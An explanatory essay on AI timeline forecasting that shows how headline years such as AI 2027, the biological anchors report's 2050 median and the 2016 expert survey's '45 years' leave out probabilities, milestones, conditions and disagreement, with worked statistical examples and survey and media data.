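# When one year stands for a whole AI forecast: AI 2027, the 2050 median and expert survey dates

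## What a forecast of a date contains and what a single year leaves out

Forecasts of advanced AI, called AI timelines, are estimates of when AI systems will reach some level of ability that would change the world a great deal, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but a common one is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Survey teams have asked AI researchers for these estimates since 2012, analysts have built models that extend trends in computing power or test results, and many individuals publish their own estimates and revise them in public.

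Careful forecasts usually spread probability over many years. A forecaster may give some probability to next year, more to the early 2030s, and some to the second half of the century. Public discussion tends to keep only one year, which goes into a title, a newspaper headline or a remark in a debate, and people then judge the forecast by this "headline year". Much of the argument over headline years concerns the dates from the expert surveys, the 2050 median in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", and the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025.

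### The parts of a dated forecast

Two people who bet on "AGI by 2030" could argue for years about who had won unless they first agreed on what counts as AGI and whether a war or a ban would call off the bet. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a technical companion to *AI 2027*, specifies both.

The milestone in AI 2027 is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. These figures let an outsider check later whether the milestone has been reached.

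The forecast also assumes that no large-scale catastrophe occurs (its examples are a solar flare, a pandemic and nuclear war), that neither governments nor AI companies slow the work down, and that nothing seriously disrupts supply chains. Someone who expects a slowdown could accept every number in the forecast and still expect a much later date.

A single year also leaves out whose view it is and when they held it. Lifland and Jurkovic each give their own figures, and they report separate ones for a group of three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. They also distinguish the output of their two models from their all-things-considered forecasts, which are their final views after allowing for factors the models omit, such as geopolitics. These figures are from April 2025, and on 7 May Lifland added corrections that made his model's dates noticeably later.

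Last comes the arrival distribution: the probabilities a forecaster gives to each possible date on which the milestone is reached.

### Median, mode and interval

A full probability distribution over dates is hard to convey in conversation, so forecasters quote parts of it. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of happening. The modal year is the single calendar year with the highest probability, though that probability can be well under 50% when the forecast is spread over decades. The 80% interval is the range of dates that leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later.

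Probability distributions for AI's arrival date are seldom symmetrical. AI cannot arrive before today, but any of several necessary steps may stall for years or generations. Probability therefore climbs quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. Statisticians call this shape a right skew, and the slow decline a long right tail. The most likely year, or mode, stays near the present, but a heavy tail makes the median later, because half of all the probability must fall before it. In a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution, the median date would fall in or right beside the modal year, and it would hardly matter which one a forecaster quoted.

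*Broad Timelines*, an early 2026 Forethought essay by Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, describes Kokotajlo's distribution at that time for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval began in 2027 and ended after 2050, so the late end was at least twenty years from the median and the early end only about three. Ord found that forecasters who disagree with Kokotajlo by decades have distributions with the same general shape, but stretched.

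### An invented forecast, worked through

An invented forecast, simple enough to check by hand, makes the numbers easier to follow. On 1 April 2025, an imaginary forecaster gives the waiting time until some milestone a lognormal distribution, with a median of 3.25 years and a spread, sigma, of 0.7. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Forecasters like this distribution because it has a long right tail and the waiting time cannot fall below zero. Lifland and Jurkovic use it for many of their models' inputs.

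The chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t* / 3.25) / 0.7), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The end of 2027 is 2.75 years after the start, so the value in the outer brackets is about −0.239 and the chance is 40.6%. The chance by the end of 2026, at 1.75 years, is 18.8%. The probability of arrival during 2027 is the difference, which is 21.7% when calculated before rounding.

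| Calendar year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from 1 April) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| 2027 | 21.7% | 40.6% |
| 2028 | 17.5% | 58.1% |
| 2029 | 12.5% | 70.6% |
| 2030 | 8.6% | 79.2% |
| 2031 | 5.9% | 85.2% |
| 2032 | 4.1% | 89.3% |
| 2033 or later | 10.7% | |

The most likely year is 2027, with a probability of about 22%, and the median date is 1 July 2028. The 80% interval runs from the end of July 2026 to March 2033, which is a wait of 1.33 to 7.97 years. These limits come from dividing and multiplying the median waiting time by about 2.45 (*e* to the power 1.28 × 0.7). The interval starts 23 months before the median date and ends nearly five years after it.

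The curve peaks in late March 2027, and the chance of arrival by then is only 24%. That chance depends only on sigma, which sets the curve's spread. The wider the spread, the less probability lies before the peak, so a very unsure forecaster will think the event probably won't have happened by her "most likely" date.

Changing sigma also moves the modal year, even when the median stays the same. With the median at 1 July 2028, a sigma of 0.2 makes 2028 the modal year, with 56% of the probability, while a sigma of 1.0 makes it 2026, with about 20%. A forecaster's most likely year can therefore move earlier just because she has become less certain, and a reader who saw only that year would conclude that she had become more alarmed.

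Readers who have the table but not the formula can still estimate the median fairly well. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) finds the bin where the cumulative probability first reaches 50% and interpolates within it. Here that bin is 2028, and interpolation puts the median in mid-July, two weeks from the exact answer. The mode is harder to recover, because under the same paper's rules a distribution has no determinate mode if its tallest bins are not adjacent.

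### Four true sentences about it

The statement "The most likely year is 2027" is correct, but a reader who sees only that will probably not guess that the forecaster gives 2027 a 22% chance, or puts 59% on later dates.

"It will probably not happen by the end of 2027" is also correct, based on the same row of the table. But it leaves out that there is a 41% chance that it will, which few people would ignore if the milestone were dangerous, and that 2027 is likelier than any other year. An opponent and a supporter of the forecaster could use this sentence and the earlier one to argue against each other, and both would be quoting correct statements.

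"The odds are even by the middle of 2028" gives a probability but leaves out the width of the distribution. It fits both a narrow forecast with a sigma of 0.2, in which arrival before 2027 is close to impossible, and a wide one, in which the chance of that is more than a quarter.

The statement "It could be after 2033" is also true, because the probability is about 8%, but it would be just as true if the probability were 1% or 60%.

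A newspaper might give the mode, 2027, in one article and the median, mid-2028, in the next, and report that the forecaster had pushed her date back by more than a year, even though her forecast had not changed. Ord adds that academics may hope readers take a single year as a median, while most people take it as the time when they can start complaining that the event has not happened.

The best single number for a forecaster to give depends on how the listener will score it. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that the median is best if the penalty is the size of the miss, and the mean is best if the penalty is the square of the miss. If only naming the right calendar year is rewarded, the modal year is best. For the invented forecast, those three answers are July 2028, May 2029 and 2027. All three are honest, and a listener who doesn't know the scoring rule cannot tell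 which one she has heard. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) tries to infer the statistic from a series of past forecasts and outcomes, but no such series exists for AGI, which will arrive at most once.

A single year from a model may also be the "arrival date with median parameters", which comes from setting every input to its median value and running the model once. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, distinguishes this date from the median arrival date. The two sometimes differ significantly. For example, if a milestone needs several stages in a row, each with its own lognormal duration, adding up the median durations gives a date earlier than the median arrival date, because a bad overrun in one stage adds far more time than a quick finish in another can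 save.

### Other things that drop out

Those sentences leave out the spread, the kind of statistic, or both. A headline year can also leave out the milestone, the condition, whose forecast it is and when it was made.

When people quote a year without its milestone, they end up comparing dates for different things. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises an interview in which Ord names fourteen common mistakes. One is to use the same words while forecasting very different things, and another is to take in point estimates and discard the error bars. "Transformative AI" is an example of the first. For Cotra it meant AI that speeds up world economic growth about tenfold. Ord means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress, and his median for it is 2038. People also disagree about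 what counts as "AGI". Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that the frontier systems of the day already did.

Dropping a condition that rules out delays makes a forecast look earlier than the forecaster expects. Suppose the invented forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and its author gives a 30% chance to a slowdown long enough to push arrival past 2030. Her overall chance of arrival by 1 July 2028 is then 70% of one half, or 35%, and her overall median is late January 2030. An article that printed "mid-2028" without the condition would put her median about a year and a half too early.

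A forecast date can belong to a person, a group or a piece of software, and their dates can differ even within one organisation. In January 2026 Lifland's all-things-considered median for the automated coder (the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding) was about a year and a half later than the date from the AI Futures Project's model. His median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model was too slow in the later stages. Since the two differences ran in opposite directions, no fixed correction could turn the model's dates into Lifland's.

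In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive, more likely than not, in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed the work substantially. (A company with such a system would rather fire its human researchers than give up the AI, even if it could have the best researchers in the world instead.) Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) discussed that forecast within the same weeks in *Quickly, There's No Time* and put the probability of reaching the milestone in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. A reader who sees only "2027" needs to know whose forecast it is to tell whether the forecaster puts the probability above or below 50%.

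The predicted date is the part of a forecast that goes out of date fastest. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because newly tested models did better than he had expected.

A forecaster has to revise a forecast as time passes without the predicted event happening, even if their view of the technology stays the same. If the hypothetical milestone has not arrived by 1 January 2027, the forecaster has to spread the 19% probability assigned to 2025 and 2026 proportionally over the rest of the distribution. The chance of arrival during 2027 then rises from 22% to 27%, and the median moves seven months later, from July 2028 to about the start of February 2029.

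## The first expert surveys and the "45 years" headline, 2012–2018

Most of the dates for human-level AI that circulated before 2012 came from individuals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast was 2029, usually cited as a single year. Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of DeepMind, gave a distribution. On 31 December 2011 he left his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, as a lognormal curve with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing as drastic as a nuclear war happened. People who cite this forecast as "2028" are quoting the mean. The curve's median is at about the start of 2027, so the forecast implied that arrival before 2028 was more likely than not.

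Al Fin's 2009 blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* is about an earlier statement of Legg's forecast. Its title ends in "2025!", but the text gives the date as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The year an expert survey produces depends partly on how the experts' distributions are combined. Early polls were small or took place at a single meeting. The oldest poll cited in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) was of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s.

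Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford University, wanted a broader sample, and from November 2012 they invited 549 people from four groups. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They then asked by what year each person saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were:

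| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

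The authors calculated the median, or middle answer, for each column separately, so possibly no respondent gave all three years in the bottom row. The mean of the 50% answers was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean. The standard deviation of the 50% answers, a measure of their spread, was 153 years.

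Respondents could also tick "never". Two did so for the 10% question, seven for the 50% question and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so the 2075 figure covers only people who thought the probability would reach 90% at some point.

The 2040 figure also depends heavily on who answered. People from the two AGI conferences, who had a professional interest in the idea, sent 42% of the replies, and their median was also 2040. The other three groups gave medians of 2048 or 2050. The paper's abstract accordingly puts the even chance "around 2040-2050". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To check whether other sceptics had also stayed away, the authors pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. They found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but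 only three replied, too few to settle the matter.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, used the same definition in early 2017 with a different sample. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts. The AI experts' median was 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's overall median, although the questions were worded almost identically.

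### The 2016 survey and its two ways of asking

The survey behind the "45 years" headlines had a larger and more clearly defined sample. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation offered payment but did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than a sample of non-respondents, but neither factor predicted the dates respondents gave.

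The team made the milestone harder than Müller and Bostrom's. High-level machine intelligence now meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The full wording, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. (AI Impacts is the research project where Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey.)

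Some respondents were instead asked about a second milestone, the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

The team also asked for dates in two ways. One half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed periods and gave the probability of arrival within each. Someone with a definite distribution in mind would give points on the same curve either way. The median answers that AI Impacts published do not lie on the same curve:

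| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50%, 90% chance | Chance within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 15, 40, 100 | 1% in 10 years, 10% in 20, 30% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 50, 90, 200 | 0% in 10 years, 0.01% in 20, 3% in 50 |

Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence typically said in 40 years. Those asked for the chance within 40 years typically said 30%. (The team had meant to ask about 50 years but mistyped it as 40.) Grace and colleagues saw the same kind of effect in all their questions about dates. They knew of no clear evidence about which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

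The gap between the milestones is harder to justify. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so full automation in the survey's sense should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents put it fifty years later, and their median probabilities for the two milestones within 20 years differ by a factor of a thousand. Before the full-automation question, respondents estimated when four specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant, but the survey cannot show which set of answers is closer to what the researchers believed.

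### From three answers to "50% in 45 years"

Each respondent supplied three points, but the team needed a probability for every year, so they assumed that each person's beliefs followed a gamma distribution. This is a family of right-skewed curves for waiting times, with one number that sets the curve's shape and another, the scale, that stretches it along the time axis. They fitted both numbers by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

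A typical respondent gave 15, 40 and 100 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 24.6 years puts the chance of arrival within *t* years at 1 − *e*^(−*t*/24.6) × (1 + *t*/24.6). At 15, 40 and 100 years that comes to 12.5%, 48% and 91%, which is close to the three answers but matches none exactly. The curve reaches 50% after 41 years instead of 40. Like every gamma curve, it also approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone might never arrive.

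Next, the team averaged the curves by calculating, for each future year, the mean of all respondents' probabilities that the milestone would have arrived by then. Suppose there were three respondents, all with shape-2 curves, whose own 50% dates were 20, 40 and 150 years away. After 43 years, their probabilities would be 88%, 54% and 8%, which average 50%. The aggregate forecast would be "a 50% chance within 43 years", although one respondent thinks the milestone is very likely to have arrived by then and another thinks it very unlikely. The median of the three dates is 40 years and their mean is 70, so the same answers could produce three different headline years.

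With the real answers, the average curve reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45, or 2025 and 2061 counting from 2016. Grace (2017) explains in *Some survey results!* that "median" in parts of the paper means the 50% point of this averaged curve, which depends on "what we guess their distributions are like from three data points". Among people who named years directly, the median answer was 40 years, which she gives as 2057.

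The paper also gives a 95% confidence interval around the curve. The team calculated it by repeatedly resampling their respondents and measuring how far the average moved. The interval shows how much the average would change with a different set of researchers. It doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed with each other, and they disagreed a great deal.

### Disagreement within the 45 years

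The aggregate 50% date was 30 years away for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those who had been undergraduates in North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Undergraduate region was only a proxy for where people came from, since many of the Asian graduates worked elsewhere by then. About 31% of respondents had studied in Asia, 27% in Europe and 25% in North America, and a different mix would have produced a different headline year.

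The researchers seem not to have known how much they disagreed. Grace reports that more than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

For the full automation of labour, the average curve reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122. The "45 years" figure excludes these answers because the team calculated a separate curve for each milestone. Grace (2022) acknowledged that the next survey's aggregate 50% date of 2059 left out the full-automation answers "biasedly". A reporter who wanted one year for "AI can do all our work" could have taken either 2061 or 2138 from the 2016 survey, depending on which question seemed to fit better.

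### From the paper to the headlines

The loss of detail begins in the paper itself. Its main result gives the time to both a 50% and a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, but a sentence later Asian respondents "expect" it in 30 years and North Americans in 74, with no probability given. In a section heading, Asians expect it 44 years sooner than North Americans.

The abstract gives the 50% probability for high-level machine intelligence, rounds 122 years to 120 and mentions the difference between Asia and North America, but it omits the 10% chance within nine years. It gives no probabilities for narrower milestones. Researchers simply "predict AI will outperform humans" at translation by 2024, at driving a truck by 2027 and at surgery by 2053. Each of those years is when an averaged curve reaches 50%, and for some milestones only a few dozen people answered. The abstract of the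 2018 journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the same dates, also without probabilities.

Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, counted 137 news stories about the paper and ranked it 16th among the most discussed papers of 2017. Katja Grace's website's *Media* page has a selection of the coverage. Eight of the 2017 headlines there give the date for AI beating people at everything:

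| Outlet | Words from the headline | 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic | "50% chance AI will outperform humans in every job in 45 years" | yes |
| CTV News | "50/50 chance machines could beat humans" | yes |
| Yahoo | "AI may beat humans at everything in 45 years" | no, but "may" |
| Daily Mail | "will outperform humans in all tasks in just 45 years" | no |
| New Scientist | "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060" | no |
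| Newsweek | "Will Best Humans At Everything By 2060" | no |
| Nature World News | "AI to Beat Humans in 2060" | no |
| Tekniikan Maailma (Finland) | in 2060 AI is better than humans at everything (translated) | no |

None of the eight mentions how much the researchers disagreed. Four of them also convert the waiting time into a calendar year and round it to 2060, which makes the estimate look like a fixed date. TechRepublic's headline keeps the probability but pairs the 45-year answer with "every job", a phrase from the question whose answer was 122 years. The Register used the longer estimate, with "Your job might be automated within 120 years", and ZDNet's headline was "Truck drivers out of jobs by 2027". That last claim goes beyond the survey, which asked when machines could do the work, not when employers would switch to them.

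News articles often gave the 50% chance below a headline that left it out. The Daily Mail story, which survives as a repost titled *AI will outperform humans in all tasks in just 45 years* (2017), includes it in the bullet points under the headline, but the opening sentence is an unqualified claim that AI will beat humans at all their own tasks in less than 50 years. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* includes it in the first sentence. AI Business opened with the unqualified claim and gave the "50 per cent chance" four sentences later.

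Some stories did report the experts' disagreement in their text. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* found that outlets often highlighted the gap between forecasts from Asia and North America. Lubin's Inverse article, *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, mentioned a "wide range of forecasts," and the blog Slate Star Codex introduced the experts' views with "Well, a lot of different things." But the abstract had already left out the spread within the forecast itself, which gave a 10% chance as early as 2025.

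People then argued with the version that left out the probability. Elon Musk responded on Twitter that it would happen sooner, around 2030 to 2040, and Nature World News contrasted his date with the experts' 2060 in its headline. The survey's average curve already gave a more than 10% chance of arrival by 2030, so respondents had not ruled out an early date, though Musk was more confident in one than the average respondent. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, rejected both dates, arguing that computers of the present kind will never write good poems or show compassion. This is a real disagreement with the survey about whether the milestone can be reached at all, and reporting the probability better would not have resolved it.

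An MIT Technology Review article made a different criticism. It suggested that "40 years" is a suspicious answer because researchers' working lives end at roughly that point, so they would never have to face being wrong. AI Impacts found no evidence for this theory. In the survey, seniority also did not predict people's dates, which counts against the theory because it implies that researchers near retirement would give earlier ones.

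### Lost qualifications in health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) measured this kind of loss in health reporting in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. Coders looked for three kinds of claim that went further than the journal article: advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, with "might increase cancer risk" below "increases cancer risk".

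Between a third and 40% of the press releases went further than the article. The news stories mostly followed them:

| Type of claim | Stories exaggerated when the release was | Stories exaggerated when the release was not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals or cells | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage, and the team found no sign that caveats reduced coverage, although caveats were rare. Because the study is observational, it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Something in the journal article might have misled both the press officer and the journalist. Sumner and colleagues also describe an earlier study of randomised trials, with 70 press releases and 41 news stories. It found only four cases where the news contained spin that was absent from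 the journal article's abstract.

The AI survey partly fits this pattern. Its abstract gave the truck-driver date without its probability, and so did ZDNet's headline. The 45-year date does not fit, because the abstract included the 50% probability and six of the eight headlines left it out. Evidence from health news suggests that journalists add exaggeration in only 10% to 18% of cases, but that range can't be fairly compared with eight headlines from an abridged list. Sumner's team coded the title and first two sentences of each story for causal claims and scored the story by its strongest statement. By that rule, the Digital Journal story would count as exaggerated despite its accurate first sentence.

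The health studies do not cover probabilities or dates, and their baseline is easier to apply because a coder can check whether an article reports a correlation or a cause. Whether "in 45 years" exaggerates "a 50% chance within 45 years" depends on how readers understand the shorter phrase, and Sumner's team did not test readers. Their finding about where errors start is more likely to apply here, because scientists usually help to draft and approve press releases, just as they write their own abstracts. A later study by members of the same group, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), reports that press releases overstated causes less after the earlier research.

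## The biological anchors report and its 2050 median, 2020–2022

The researchers surveyed in 2012 and 2016 gave dates without showing how they reached them. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, built her forecast from stated assumptions that readers could change. She wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it in September 2020 as a draft of more than 200 pages, including appendices, along with a computer model.

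Cotra's milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she discusses the measurable version, a tenfold speed-up in economic growth. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so it would have to grow by 20–30% a year and double in less than four years.

Cotra estimated when an AI project could first afford enough computation to train a single model that would bring about that event, and she used that date as a guide to when the event itself would happen. *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains why she focused on computation. Researchers can measure computation in standard units, unlike data or algorithms. Many of the algorithms behind deep learning's success were also decades old and worked well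 only once researchers had more computing power.

### The anchors and their weights

Cotra first needed to estimate how many operations (single steps of arithmetic) it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained one, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation went into producing it. The answer depends on what counts as producing a brain, so she made six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

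The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain does between birth and age 32. The raw figure is about 10²⁷ operations. Cotra thought this was far too low, because engineers rarely match the efficiency of nature and because it implied a substantial chance that the computation used for AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II, was already enough. She settled on about 10²⁸.

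The evolution anchor is the total computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed as much per second as a nematode worm. That gives about 10⁴¹ operations, ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

Three more anchors assume a neural network that performs as much computation as a brain in each "subjective second", the time the network takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Their sizes depend on how much training the network needs, which depends on the "effective horizon length", Cotra's term for the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. That may be a single sentence for a true-or-false question about the sentence, or months of experience for a skill like running a research project. Cotra split the possible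 lengths into short, medium and long, one for each anchor.

The genome anchor assumes a network with the same brain-like speed but only as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Horizon, in subjective time | Typical size in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
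| Genome | long | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that a transformative model needs far more computation than any of the anchors suggest. For comparison, Google trained PaLM, a 2022 large language model, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

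### From computation to a year

Three trends then determine when a project can pay for a given amount of computation.

- **Algorithms.** Cotra assumed that better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a ceiling that differs between anchors. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured a faster rate for image recognition, a halving every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra chose a slower one because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, whereas nobody can yet practise on a transformative model.
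- **Prices.** The cost of an operation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling about a millionfold.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The figure then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit she took from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

A simplified version of the calculation can be done by hand. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. By 2025 it buys four times as many, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, those operations do the work of 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods. After that, the affordable amount grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches its limit in about 2042, and about 1.8-fold a year from then on. If every anchor has exactly its typical size, they become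 affordable in these years:

| Year | Anchor that becomes affordable | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Lifetime | 5% |
| 2037 | Short horizon | 20% |
| 2040 | Genome | 30% |
| 2044 | Medium horizon | 60% |
| 2054 | Long horizon | 80% |
| 2070 | Evolution | 90% |

The total passes 50% in 2044, when the medium horizon anchor becomes affordable. Cotra's model spreads each anchor over many possible sizes, calculates the chance that each is affordable in each year, and takes the weighted average of those chances, which turns the steps into a smooth curve. It also includes ceilings on algorithmic progress, which the hand calculation ignores and which delay the larger anchors. The model's median is 2052.

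Moving 20 points of weight from the medium to the long horizon shifts the hand calculation's median from 2044 to 2054. Cotra named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty in the report, and neither biology nor chip prices determine it.

The full model gave about an 8% chance by 2030, 17% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its 80% interval starts in 2031 and has no definite end, because the model puts 10% of its weight beyond all the anchors, so its probability never passes 90%.

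These are the chances that a project could afford the training run. Cotra thought they were too high for the early years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and too low for the later ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Her own forecast was about 15% by 2036, slightly below the model's figure, and 50% by about 2050, slightly above it.

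Other people's views differed more from the model's results. Entrants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, estimated several of the model's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that they expected transformative AI later than the date Cotra's model produces from their estimates.

### How "2050" came to stand for the report

Cotra rounded the model's 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, according to Epoch AI. But a round year is also easier to remember and repeat than a table of probabilities.

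In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter. Her reasons were that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view and that there might be errors.

Some early readers separated the method from the date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project and already expected AI sooner than Cotra did, commented under the announcement that her report was the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. He compared the framework to a climate model and thought everyone should derive their forecasts from some variation on it. But he thought her estimate of the computation needed was much too high, and he saw 2050 as the result of her inputs to the framework.

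Most people met the report through summaries. The best-known was by Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, who wrote for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he described the underlying research as almost entirely an attempt to forecast "one number", the date when transformative AI would arrive. He told readers they could roughly treat the report's curve as the probability of arrival by each year, though the report itself had more nuance. That reading treats the probability that a project could afford transformative AI as the probability that it will have arrived.

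Karnofsky gave the forecast as probabilities for three dates rather than as one year: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. By then, three medians for the same report were in circulation: 2052 from the model, 2050 from Cotra and 2055 from Karnofsky. The differences are small compared with an 80% interval at least seventy years wide, and "around 2050" covered all three.

### Yudkowsky's objection

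Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The blogger Scott Alexander retold the argument in *Biological Anchors* (2022) on Astral Codex Ten.

Yudkowsky argues mainly that the resources a brain uses are a poor guide to when engineers will build a machine that matches it, because the machine will work differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would conclude that AGI should have arrived once computers could draw 20 watts. He thinks that forecasting from the number of operations a brain performs is the same mistake, though operations seem a more plausible unit than watts.

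Yudkowsky also argued that people had made such estimates before and that they had not worked. Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 exactly fits Platt's law, an old joke that strong AI is always thirty years away from the date of the forecast. Yudkowsky expected that two years before the end of the world, someone would still be publishing a biologically inspired estimate that put strong AI thirty years away.

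Platt's law fits the forecasts from this period poorly. It matches Müller and Bostrom's 2012 poll, which had a median of 2040, but the average curve from the 2016 survey reached 50% after 45 years, and Shane Legg's forecast at the end of 2011 had a median only 15 years away. Under the law, the date should also move later as time passes. In the dialogue, the report's defender answers that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. If that is correct, the date stayed the same as the time remaining shrank, as it should in a useful forecast. Cotra's next median, in 2022, was 18 years away.

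The central claim holds up better. In the hand calculation above, the anchors become affordable anywhere from 2027 to 2070, so the biology alone leaves a range of more than forty years. Most of the narrowing comes from Cotra's weights.

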